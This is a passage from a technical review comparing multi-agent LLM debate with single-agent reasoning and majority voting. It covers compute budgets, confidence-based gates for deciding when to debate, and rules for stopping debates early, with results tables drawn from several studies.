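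Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison with stronger models that reason at length before answering: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Multi-hop questions require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. The single agent could spend the whole allowance of reasoning tokens on one call. In the debate, two debaters answered and then criticised each other, sharing the same allowance, and an aggregator chose the final answer. These are the averages over four models and two question sets:

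| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for either method to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent leads debate by one to three points on average, though the lead shrinks to less than a point at the largest budgets. Results vary widely between models. With 1,000 tokens on the harder question set, the DeepSeek model scored 40.7% alone and 31.5% in debate. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate at every budget from 500 tokens up, scoring 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone at 5,000 tokens. Asking Gemini to think longer before answering closed most of that gap, which suggests that the single agent had not been using its full budget.

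Tran and Kiela's accounting favours debate. They count only reasoning tokens, so rereading each other's messages doesn't use up any of the debaters' budget. The budget is also an upper limit, and the single agent used much less of it than the multi-agent designs did.

Their theoretical argument is about lost information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, including its own reasoning, and M the messages that agents compute from C and pass on. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states:

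I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information of Y and C, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The best possible reader of the messages therefore makes at least as many errors as the best possible reader of the full context.

This argument is correct but weaker than it looks. In the usual debate every debater also sees the question, so each lacks only the other debaters' private reasoning. The inequality also describes ideal readers, who would know the answer to a school arithmetic problem without any working. Real models need written working because they aren't ideal, and a second attempt or a criticism may help them for the same reason. The argument gives a reason to expect some loss from passing messages, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether something else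 outweighs it.

Tran and Kiela allow for one case in which a multi-agent system could do better than a single agent. If a model makes poor use of its context, because the text is long or full of errors, it may get less information from that text than a well-made message would carry. They tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but a multi-agent system did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't clearly put the multi-agent system ahead. That system was a chain of workers following a plan, so the test provides little evidence about debate in particular.

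### When reading leaves less room for reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues turn the competition between reading and reasoning into a theory with a definite break-even point. It starts from the formula given earlier for the room a debater has left to reason, g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c, which is the context window less the question, the other debaters' messages and a small overhead. A single agent's accuracy then depends on g:

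β(g) = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which the agent reaches half of p_max, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises around that point. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the curve by cutting off single agents at different lengths, with no debate involved. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics they got p_max = 87.4%, g₀ = 256 tokens and κ = 6.9. With a window of 2,500 tokens and their average message lengths, the formulas give:

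| Debaters | Tokens left for reasoning | Accuracy of each debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,308 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 1,348 | 87.4% |
| 6 | 708 | 87.3% |
| 7 | 388 | 82.7% |
| 8 | 68 | below 0.1% |

With up to six debaters, reading one another's answers does not reduce accuracy. Adding a seventh lowers accuracy by nearly five points, and adding an eighth leaves each debater too little room to finish a solution.

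Against this loss stands the benefit of more votes, which correlated mistakes limit. If ρ is the correlation between two debaters' errors, n debaters are worth this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

If the correlation between debaters' votes is ρ = 0.3, four debaters are equivalent to n_eff = 2.1 independent voters, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3. The accuracy of the vote rises with δ√n_eff, where δ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most popular wrong one. Adding voters helps until the gain from one more no longer makes up for the reduced space for reasoning, so the best group size is smaller when the context window is smaller.

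Self-consistency gets the same votes without the reading. Each sample has g_SC = W − q − c tokens for reasoning. Write φ(g) for β(g)/p_max, the share of its best accuracy that an agent reaches with g tokens, and Δp for the amount by which reading the others raises that best accuracy. Debate can beat self-consistency only if:

Δp × φ(g) > p_max × (φ(g_SC) − φ(g))

The left side is what a debater gains from the content of the messages, and the right side is what it loses by having less room. In the table, φ(g) is 0.946 for seven debaters, so reading six other answers would have to raise the best accuracy by about five points to offset the loss. For four debaters, almost any improvement would be enough. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δp directly in four combinations of model and task and found that it was small, and sometimes negative.

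A comparison of debate and self-consistency covered five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tasks, seven window sizes and groups of two to eight, for a total of 980 settings. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of them, but many of these were ties. Under a statistical test on the same settings, self-consistency was clearly better in 57%, debate was clearly better in 0.5%, and the remaining 42.5% were too close to call.

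Small context windows explain most of debate's losses. At 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points, or by 13.7 excluding the settings where debaters had almost no room. For Qwen on school mathematics, the lead fell below one point at about 6,000 tokens and stayed near zero up to 32,000. With current windows, few people running a debate would see such large losses, so the near-tie at large windows matters more to them. Debate used twice as many calls to reach that near-tie, because every debater answered and then revised, while self-consistency drew one answer per group member.

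### Results in favour of debate

Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate scored higher than self-consistency. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and compared the methods by estimated processor time, up to about 20 times that of a single pass. The single pass scored 64.3%. Self-consistency did best with ten samples, scoring 68.7%, and debate did best with four debaters and two rounds, scoring 70.0%.

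Debate's lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions out of 1,000. Wunderlich and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of error of about three points either way, so the lead could easily be chance. A paired comparison would be more precise, since both methods answered the same questions, but the paper doesn't report one. Debate also had more chances to produce a high score, because its best result comes from varying the numbers of both debaters and rounds, while self-consistency varies only the number of samples.

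A method called mixture-of-agents scored 71.4%, higher than either. Several copies of the model answer, a second layer of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones, and after a few layers one copy writes the final answer. Each layer sees answers only from the layer before it, much like a debate with last-round visibility. The method's 2.7-point lead over self-consistency is harder to dismiss, although it is also within the margin. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets below three times that of a single pass.

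They also advise adding debaters before adding rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of debaters up to four, then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two debaters and made no visible difference with more than two. The best debate result always came from two rounds, including on a second benchmark and with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Other studies support the advice to use few rounds. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% after round 1 and 87.2% after round 2, with no further gain through round 5. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen's average fell from 73.8% to 70.5% when they increased the revision rounds from two to five. Using fewer rounds also takes less compute for the same number of messages. In the running example, four debaters over two rounds and two debaters over four rounds both produce eight messages, but the first setup uses the compute of 12.8 single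 passes and the second uses that of 14.2. The user also waits for two rounds instead of four.

The boldest claim for debate comes from *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (September 2026), whose stated result is the first debate method to beat voting on every benchmark tested at the same cost. The debaters are three different models, from the Grok, GPT and Mistral families, and they speak for three rounds. A small network, trained by trial and error on example questions, decides which earlier messages each debater reads. The paper gives costs as a percentage of a debate in which everyone reads everything:

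| Questions | Trained debate | Cost | Best vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics | 68.17% | 98.6% | 64.00% | 107.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 68.67% | 97.6% | 63.33% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.33% | 99.4% | 66.17% | 78.9% |

The MMLU-Pro result doesn't support the claim, because the difference is only 0.16 points and the vote used a fifth less compute. Each test set has 100 questions, so one question is worth a full point, and fractions appear only because the paper averages repeated runs. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Pairing the answers question by question would narrow that margin, but not enough to make a 0.16-point difference meaningful.

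The leads of four and five points in mathematics and science are more interesting, though they come from equally small samples. The debate's network also learned from about 100 to 150 training questions per benchmark, an advantage the vote lacked. In a later run on the mathematics problems with a newer Grok model, the trained version scored 65.2%, the same network without training 63.3%, and the vote 62.5%. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from training. A fairer comparison might use a vote that had also learned from examples, for instance which model to trust. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, weighting the votes by each model's accuracy increased the vote's lead over debate.

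### Why the studies disagree

Debate can appear to perform much worse than the alternatives when models have too little room for text. Nguyen and colleagues imposed this limit deliberately. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, long transcripts accidentally filled the context windows of five models, which then returned empty answers that the scoring program marked wrong. Debate trailed matched sampling by 1.84 points before the researchers noticed the problem and by 0.06 after they reran the affected cases with larger windows. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model with ample room, so their debaters could read the debate and still have room to reason. When the window is large enough, debate and voting mostly differ by a few points at most, and small samples can shift the difference either way.

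Using different models is a less convincing explanation. Different models make different mistakes, so debate between them should correct more errors, and the mixed teams in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* did well. But in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which tested 80 mixed teams of three, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same three models (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6). With teams of four models, debate only matched voting. Mixing models helped mainly because the vote could combine their strengths, which doesn't require debate. Wunderlich and colleagues also found debate ahead when the models were identical copies.

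Question difficulty affects the comparison because no method can improve on answers that are already right. Wunderlich and colleagues grouped questions by how often a single pass solved them. With 15 to 20 times the single-pass budget, accuracy averaged across all the methods rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. A test full of easy questions will therefore show a tie between methods. Hard questions don't reliably favour debate, though. On hard questions, debate lowered the accuracy of the small models tested by Bertalanič and Fortuna but raised that of the stronger models in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. Perhaps a debater must be able to recognise a correct argument to benefit from one.

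The results depend only partly on how researchers equalise the budget. Tran and Kiela did not count rereading against the debaters' budget, and Choi and colleagues gave voting only a third as many calls as debate, yet debate did worse on average in both studies. Wunderlich and colleagues count processor time, which gives reading little weight and so favours debate. A stricter count would have allowed self-consistency more samples, but that method had already stopped improving at ten.

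The same budget can also be used to run a larger model. A single pass of the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.3% on MMLU-Pro, while every method that Wunderlich and colleagues tried with the 8-billion-parameter version scored below 53%. The single pass also used less computation than the most elaborate of the small-model runs.

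## Deciding which questions to debate

A single pass answers many questions correctly, and debating those questions uses extra tokens without improving the answers. A gate is a test that a program applies to the first answer to decide whether to debate the question.

### What a perfect gate would save

Fan and colleagues ran both a single pass and a debate on the same questions and counted the four possible outcomes. On MedQA's medical exam questions, they found:

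| Single pass | Debate | Effect of the debate | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrects the answer | 11.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils the answer | 6.6% |
| Right | Right | Confirms the answer | 70.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Fails to mend the answer | 11.5% |

Debating everything raises accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9%, a gain of 5.3 points (11.9 − 6.6). A perfect gate would debate only the 11.9% of questions that debate corrects, and accuracy would reach 88.5%. The expected cost per question is:

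expected cost = C₁ + tD

Debating only some questions uses an average of C₁ + tD tokens per question, where C₁ is the number of tokens used for the first answer, t is the trigger rate (the share of questions debated) and D is the number of tokens used for a debate. At MedQA's token counts, a perfect gate would use 653 + 0.119 × 4,034, or about 1,130 tokens per question, which is 72% fewer than debating every question.

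A gate that detected wrong answers, but couldn't predict which ones a debate would correct, would do nearly as well. It would debate 23.4% of the questions and reach the same 88.5% accuracy for about 1,600 tokens. A gate that picked questions at random would gain only about half a point for every 10% of questions debated, so a useful gate has to gain more than that.

If 20% of questions go to the three-round debate in the running example, the average compute per question is 1 + 0.2 × 9.7, or 2.9 single passes. If the first answer also serves as one debater's opening message, the average falls to 2.7.

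Gating shortens the average wait but lengthens the longest waits, because a debate starts only after the first answer is finished. On MedQA, a single pass took 1.4 seconds and a debate took 11.5, so with gating a debated question would take about 13 seconds.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest gates use the model's confidence in its first answer. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called DOWN. DOWN measures this confidence by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. When these probabilities aren't available, DOWN asks the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

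If the score is above a threshold, the first answer stands. Otherwise two more debaters answer, each of the three reads the other two answers with their confidence scores and revises its own, and a vote decides. A debate takes six calls, one of which the program has already made, so the average number of calls is 1 + 5t. The trigger rates below follow from the averages that Eo and colleagues report for story puzzles (MuSR) and for yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA):

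| Model | Calls, MuSR | Debated | Calls, StrategyQA | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.50 | 10% | 2.53 | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.48 | 10% | 3.16 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.80 | 16% | 1.92 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.02 | 0.4% | 1.07 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.28 | 6% | 2.64 | 33% |

In seven of the ten cases, DOWN scored higher than debating every question and used about half the calls or fewer. But debate can't explain all of its gains. With Llama 3.3 70B, DOWN debated only about three of the 756 MuSR questions, yet it got about 11 more right than a single pass did, a gain of 1.5 points. Most of that gain must come from some other difference, perhaps in the prompts.

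Yoa and colleagues use a stricter signal in their method, LASE. It checks only the tokens of the final answer, because an average over a long solution can hide one doubtful number among hundreds of routine words. LASE triggers further discussion if the lowest probability among these tokens falls below one threshold or the highest entropy exceeds another. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

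The discussion also uses less compute than a full debate. A critic challenges the first answer, then the model that wrote it, called the leader, revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, a helper and then an "expert" may offer advice.

On 500 competition mathematics problems with GPT-4.1-mini, Yoa and colleagues raised LASE's probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95. The share of questions that triggered a discussion rose from 21% to 43%, and average use rose from 1,800 to 3,100 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single agent. Accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%, compared with 73.0% for the single agent, so doubling the number of discussions added at most five correct answers. At the main setting, LASE used 1.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, which had low confidence more often, it used 4.6 times as many, but accuracy rose from 25.7% to 32.9%.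 A vote of seven answers reached 31.8% accuracy and used more tokens than LASE.

Yoa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the benefit:

gain in accuracy ≥ t × ρ × δ

Here ρ is the minimum chance that, on an uncertain question, at least one adviser gives a response that clearly favours the correct answer, and δ is the minimum improvement when the leader reads such a response. The proof assumes that discussion does no harm on average when no adviser gives such a response. That is a large assumption, because debate turned many correct answers into wrong ones on MedQA. The measured benefit is also small. With 21.4% of questions sent to discussion, overall accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so accuracy on the discussed questions rose by only about five points.

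*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, June 2026), a study of student essays, gives evidence that a gate can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. Models had to decide whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. A fast Gemini model estimated the probability of each label. If the top label's probability was below the threshold, two debaters argued for the two most likely labels over two rounds, and a stronger Gemini model judged. The score below is macro F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and gives the three labels equal weight.

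| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0% | 0.562 |
| 0.60 | 12% | 0.583 |
| 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 |
| Debate everything | 100% | 0.561 |

With the threshold at 0.70, debate improved 84 labels and worsened 48. When the models debated all 2,407 pairs, the counts were 249 and 236. Baba and Chudziak grouped the changes by the first model's confidence margin. Below a margin of 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Above 0.8, it changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. They suggest that in those cases a debater with a weak position could still mislead the judge with a plausible argument.

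The pattern makes sense, but the numbers in the two bands are small enough that chance could explain either one. The split of 84 to 48 is more convincing, although Baba and Chudziak chose the threshold using the same pairs they tested it on. The judge was also a stronger model than the one that gave the first answer, and it scored 0.578 on its own. Sending the uncertain pairs straight to the stronger model might have produced much of the gain without a debate, but Baba and Chudziak didn't test this.

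### A trained classifier

Fan and colleagues argue that a confidence score leaves out useful signs of hesitation in the text. Their method, iMAD, works in four steps:

1. One model answers the question step by step, argues against its own answer, then confirms a final choice and states its confidence in both positions. This takes a single call.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the response. They include the length and type of the question, readability, sentence complexity, hedges such as "maybe", contrast words such as "however", and the stated confidence.
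3. A small neural network turns the features into a score from 0 to 1.
4. If the score is below 0.7, two debaters and a judge debate the question. Otherwise the first answer stands.

Fan and colleagues trained the network on answers to two other datasets, one about medical research and one about images, with each answer labelled right or wrong. They also tried labelling each answer by whether a debate had corrected it, which is closer to what a gate has to predict. This worked poorly because only 6 to 9% of the examples were positive, and because a debate might correct an answer on one run and fail on the next, so nearly identical responses could have opposite labels.

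These are the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the share of correctable errors that iMAD sent to debate.

| Questions | Single pass | Always debate | iMAD | Perfect gate | Debated by iMAD | Correctable errors debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 60% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% | 7.5% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 21.9% | 85% |
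| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 93.2% | 4.4% | 53% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 7.2% | 47% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 10.1% | 72% |

On MedQA, iMAD matched the accuracy of debating every question while using 1,300 tokens per question instead of 4,034. The token-use formula predicts about 1,200, and the self-critique probably accounts for the difference. The largest gain in accuracy came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where debating every question changed 14.0% of the answers from right to wrong, compared with 2.7% for iMAD. Removing the self-critique also hurt accuracy most on GSM8K, where it fell to 77.6%.

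Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9% of iMAD's decisions about whether to debate were beneficial, but this figure overstates how well iMAD chooses. It counts as beneficial every skipped debate that would not have corrected an error, so a program that never debated would score 95.1% on the same questions. On MMLU, never debating would score 93.1%, higher than iMAD's 92.4%. The share of correctable errors sent to debate is more informative, and it is 60% or less on four of the six datasets.

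### Disagreement among first answers

A program can also request several first answers and start a debate only if they differ. This requires no training or access to token probabilities, but it uses more compute before any debate begins. With k first answers, the expected compute is kC₁ + tD, minus any compute saved by reusing those answers as the debate's opening round.

The share of questions sent to debate also rises with k, the number of answers sampled. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Two independent answers differ 18% of the time, while six fail to all agree 47% of the time. A gate that samples six answers therefore sends many questions to debate that a plain vote would get right.

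In *SVR-MAD*, Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026) apply this rule with six agents. Before testing any method, they removed every question on which all six agreed, because they considered debate unnecessary there. Their results therefore don't measure how much computation the rule saves or how many unanimous answers were wrong. Skipping debate on the wrong ones may lose little, since no agent starts with the correct answer, but copies of one model can easily agree on the same mistake.

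The questions that remained do allow a useful comparison between debating and voting when the first answers disagree. All methods started from the same six answers:

| Model and questions | Vote of six | Tokens | SVR-MAD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad mathematics | 36.7% | 45,400 | 42.8% | 82,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert questions | 13.9% | 14,100 | 21.4% | 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad mathematics | 31.8% | 20,200 | 41.5% | 91,700 |
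| DeepSeek-V3.1, expert questions | 14.1% | 9,800 | 16.7% | 30,300 |

Debate beat the vote in all four cases, by 2.6 to 9.7 points. It does less well in most comparisons on unfiltered questions, which suggests that debate is more useful when the debaters start with different answers. But debate used more tokens than the vote. The same number of tokens would have allowed a vote of 11 to 27 answers, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test. A gate that triggers more samples instead of a debate is the natural alternative to all the methods in this section.

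*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) decides which questions to debate by combining disagreement with a check for mismatches between a model's confidence and the likelihood of its text. The whole system, which also changes how the judging works, cut token use by nearly 50%.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents check whether evidence supported a claim, then trained a small model on their verdicts, confidence and disagreement. Using this model to choose which claims needed a second round saved 24 to 45% of tokens. Ji found no loss of accuracy, but 50 claims per dataset were too few to rule out a loss of several points.

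### Confident wrong answers

Every gate here can fail when the model's first answer is wrong but there is no sign of uncertainty. In tests by Yoa and colleagues, answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.99 were correct 85.5% of the time, and LASE would normally not send the wrong ones to debate. Fan and colleagues found that Gemini often stated high confidence in wrong answers, sometimes higher than in correct ones.

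Stated confidence can still be unreliable in newer models. Ji measured how well GPT-5.5's stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first-round AUROC was 0.535, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

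Token probabilities may be more informative than stated confidence, at least for the first speaker. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used them to detect serious reasoning failures in debates about essay scores, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the opening speaker and 0.634 for the critic who replied. This favours using the opening answer's token probabilities to decide whether to debate, but another model labelled the failures, and the results cover only essay scoring.

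These signals are even less reliable on hard questions. Jiang and colleagues ranked their six agents by stated confidence and by two measures based on token probabilities. When at least four agents were correct, the top-ranked agent was correct 67 to 87% of the time, depending on the signal and model. When only one was correct, this fell to 5 to 34%. A randomly chosen agent would be correct at least 67% of the time in the easier group and 17% in the harder one, so some signals were worse than chance on the hard questions.

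Yoa and colleagues defend not debating confident errors, arguing that a model that is sure of a flawed argument tends to resist criticism and that copies of the same model often share its blind spots. In Fan and colleagues' data on MMLU, debate could correct 87% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to debate but only 38% of those it skipped. Confident errors do seem harder to correct, but debate could still fix many of them.

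The questions that debate would correct are hard to identify. On MMLU, iMAD debated and corrected 3.4% of all questions but skipped another 3.5% that debate would have corrected. Fan and colleagues explain that many of these skipped questions are short and factual, so a wrong answer can sound fluent and show few signs of hesitation. Debating every skipped question would correct that 3.5% but make 3.2% wrong, for a net gain of 0.3 points at more than three times the computation. On MedQA, debating every skipped question would lower accuracy by 0.1 points. Once iMAD has picked out the hesitant answers, debating the rest adds almost no accuracy on average, and only a better signal for choosing questions would change that.

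### New tasks and new models

A threshold that works on one task may trigger far too many or too few debates on another. For Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, Eo and colleagues moved DOWN's threshold by 0.1 in each direction. DOWN triggered debate on 4% of the questions at the lower threshold, 31% at the chosen one and 51% at the higher one. Accuracy barely changed, with 160 to 164 of 229 answers correct, so the main harm from a badly set threshold was wasted computation.

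In Baba and Chudziak's study, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 more than tripled the number of debates. The model probably gave its estimates in round figures, so hundreds of pairs crossed the threshold together. When estimates cluster like this, a developer can't set the budget precisely by adjusting the threshold.

Choosing DOWN's threshold also requires questions with known answers. Eo and colleagues choose among 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a score that rewards both accuracy and skipped debates. When Fan and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.8 for Gemini, DOWN scored lower than iMAD on all six datasets and slightly lower than a single pass on OKVQA. The fixed threshold put DOWN at a disadvantage, but anyone starting a new task without labelled examples faces the same problem.

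iMAD transfers better between tasks. Fan and colleagues used one classifier and one threshold for all six datasets, none of which they had used in training. For GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.0, however, they generated new training answers, retrained the classifier and chose a new threshold. The evidence therefore supports moving iMAD to new questions but not to a new model without retraining.

The reported savings for these two models are also hard to explain. On MedQA with GPT-5 nano, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 91.6%, so if debate produced the gain, iMAD must have triggered debates on at least 3.9% of the questions. Debates averaged 46,352 tokens, so iMAD should have used at least about 3,400 tokens per question, but the reported figure is 2,165. Either these debates were much shorter than average, or the self-critique prompt alone improved the first answers.

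Developers can check a gate on their own questions by debating a small random sample of those it skips. Debating 5% of the skipped questions adds about 170 tokens per question, based on MedQA's token usage. The sample shows how often a debate would have changed the answer, but someone still needs to know the right answer to tell whether each change fixed a mistake or introduced one.

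## Stopping a debate early

Once a gate has allowed a debate to start, a stopping rule determines after each round whether it should continue. The rules that use the least compute count rounds or compare answers, which a program can do without calling a model. Others depend on a judge's opinion of the arguments.

### What a stop after round 2 saves

The earlier example, with two debaters, a judge and 500-token messages, might allow up to four rounds. The debaters open with different answers. In round 2, one finds a mistake in its working and switches to the other's answer, so the program ends the debate because the answers match.

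| Tokens | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters read | 3,200 | 11,200 |
| Debaters write | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last two rounds would have taken 3.5 times as much reading as the first two, for the same amount of writing. The judge also has 2,000 fewer tokens to read. Skipping half the rounds therefore cuts the price by 58%, from 14.2 times that of a single pass to 5.9 times. Since the debaters agree, the program could also leave out the judge, which would lower the price to 4.7 times that of a single pass.

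Because later rounds use more compute, the average number of rounds is a poor guide to the compute used. Suppose half of all debates stop after round 1 and the other half run for five rounds. The average is three rounds, but the average compute per debate equals 11.1 single passes, compared with 9.7 if every debate ran for exactly three rounds.

### Rules that compare answers

With a short, fixed limit on rounds, a debate needs no test for when to stop. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi describe a version of their judged debate that has only one round. Several advocates defend each candidate answer in parallel, so the judge gets more arguments without further exchanges.

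A stable-majority rule ends the debate once the most common answer has stayed the same for a set number of rounds. It takes no account of how large the majority is, or of how many debaters are still changing their minds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, add a measure of both:

Uₜ = Hₜ / (2 log n) + cₜ / (2n)

Here n is the number of debaters and cₜ is how many of them changed their answer between round t − 1 and round t. Hₜ is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of debaters giving each answer. The first term is 0 when everyone agrees and ½ when everyone gives a different answer. The second is 0 when no one has changed their answer and ½ when everyone has. The debate stops when, for two consecutive rounds, Uₜ is below ⅓ and the majority answer is unchanged.

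Suppose six of eight debaters give one answer, two give another, and one of the eight has just switched. Then Uₜ = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20, which is low enough to stop the debate. A four-to-four split in which nobody switches scores even lower, at 0.17, and a stable split of three, three and two scores 0.26. The rule therefore also stops debates that are stuck, provided the program breaks ties the same way each time. It may well be right to stop then, but the "majority" answer could have the support of only three of the eight debaters.

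Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, look for stuck debates explicitly and handle them differently from agreement:

1. Two different models answer independently. If their answers match, the program returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, each model reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The debate ends if they now agree.
3. The program keeps two counters. One goes up when the debaters swap answers, the other when both stick to conflicting answers. Each returns to zero when its pattern breaks.
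4. When either counter reaches 2, or the debate reaches its round limit, five more models vote. Some of them work from scratch and the others read a summary of the debate.

A pair that moves from A and B to B and A, and then back again, has swapped twice, so its debate ends after round 3. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the MMLU questions ended at these stages:

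| Stage | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers match | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Agreement during the debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Extra vote | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |
| All questions | 100% | 86.3% | 1,977 |

Liu and colleagues also switched off each rule in turn. Without the check on the opening answers, the average rose from 1,977 tokens to 3,951. Without the two counters, it rose to 2,753. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points either time. Most of the saving therefore came from skipping debates entirely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the counters saved only 11% of the tokens. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher with them, a difference of only about five questions.

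### A fixed limit against adaptive rules

An adaptive rule should in theory beat a fixed limit, because it can give hard questions more rounds than easy ones. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debating for up to 14 rounds. In each round after the first, every debater read the latest responses of two others, picked at random. The final answer was the majority's. These are averages over five benchmarks of science, school mathematics and exam questions:

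| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (14 rounds) | 76.87% | 57,400 |
| Fixed limit of three rounds | 77.33% | 12,400 |
| Stable majority | 76.13% | 13,800 |
| Stable majority and low Uₜ | 77.20% | 18,600 |

The fixed limit used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and scored slightly higher. Both adaptive rules used more tokens than the fixed limit, and neither scored higher. The accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods, since repeated runs on a single benchmark often varied by several points. The token differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

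This result is partly due to how the adaptive rules work. They need two successive comparisons between rounds, and the first is possible only after round 2, so they can't stop before round 3. At best, they could only match the fixed limit's compute use. A rule that needed only one comparison could stop after round 2 and might compete with the fixed limit on compute, but it would also be more likely to stop by mistake.

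On GPQA, where the debaters changed their answers most, the rule based on Uₜ used 38,300 tokens per question, twice as many as the fixed limit, and scored 44.0% against 43.3%. That 0.7-point gain is small compared with the standard deviation of 5.3 points across the rule's repeated runs. The way the rules are constructed doesn't explain why the extra rounds helped so little. An adaptive rule adds rounds on questions where the debaters remain unsettled, and this evidence suggests that debating those questions further rarely produces the right answer.

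The 78% saving is measured against a 14-round debate, which is longer than most people would run, and average accuracy was already close to its peak between rounds 2 and 5. Wang, Li and colleagues couldn't distinguish the accuracy of round 3 from that of round 2, so the limit could perhaps be even lower. On the other hand, their debaters read only two messages per round, so every round after the first takes about the same amount of computation. If the debaters reread a growing transcript, stopping at round 3 would save a larger share.

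They then repeated the comparison with three other models, by checking what the answer would have been if a 14-round debate had stopped at round 3. These are the results for the two larger models:

| Model and questions | Accuracy at round 3 | Accuracy at round 14 | Tokens at round 3 | Tokens at round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.67% | 93.33% | 7,000 | 27,900 |
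| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.33% | 96.00% | 9,100 | 40,100 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 60.67% | 62.67% | 17,400 | 53,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ARC-Challenge | 88.00% | 84.67% | 5,900 | 26,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GSM8K | 99.33% | 98.67% | 6,400 | 26,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 58.67% | 54.67% | 10,900 | 46,800 |

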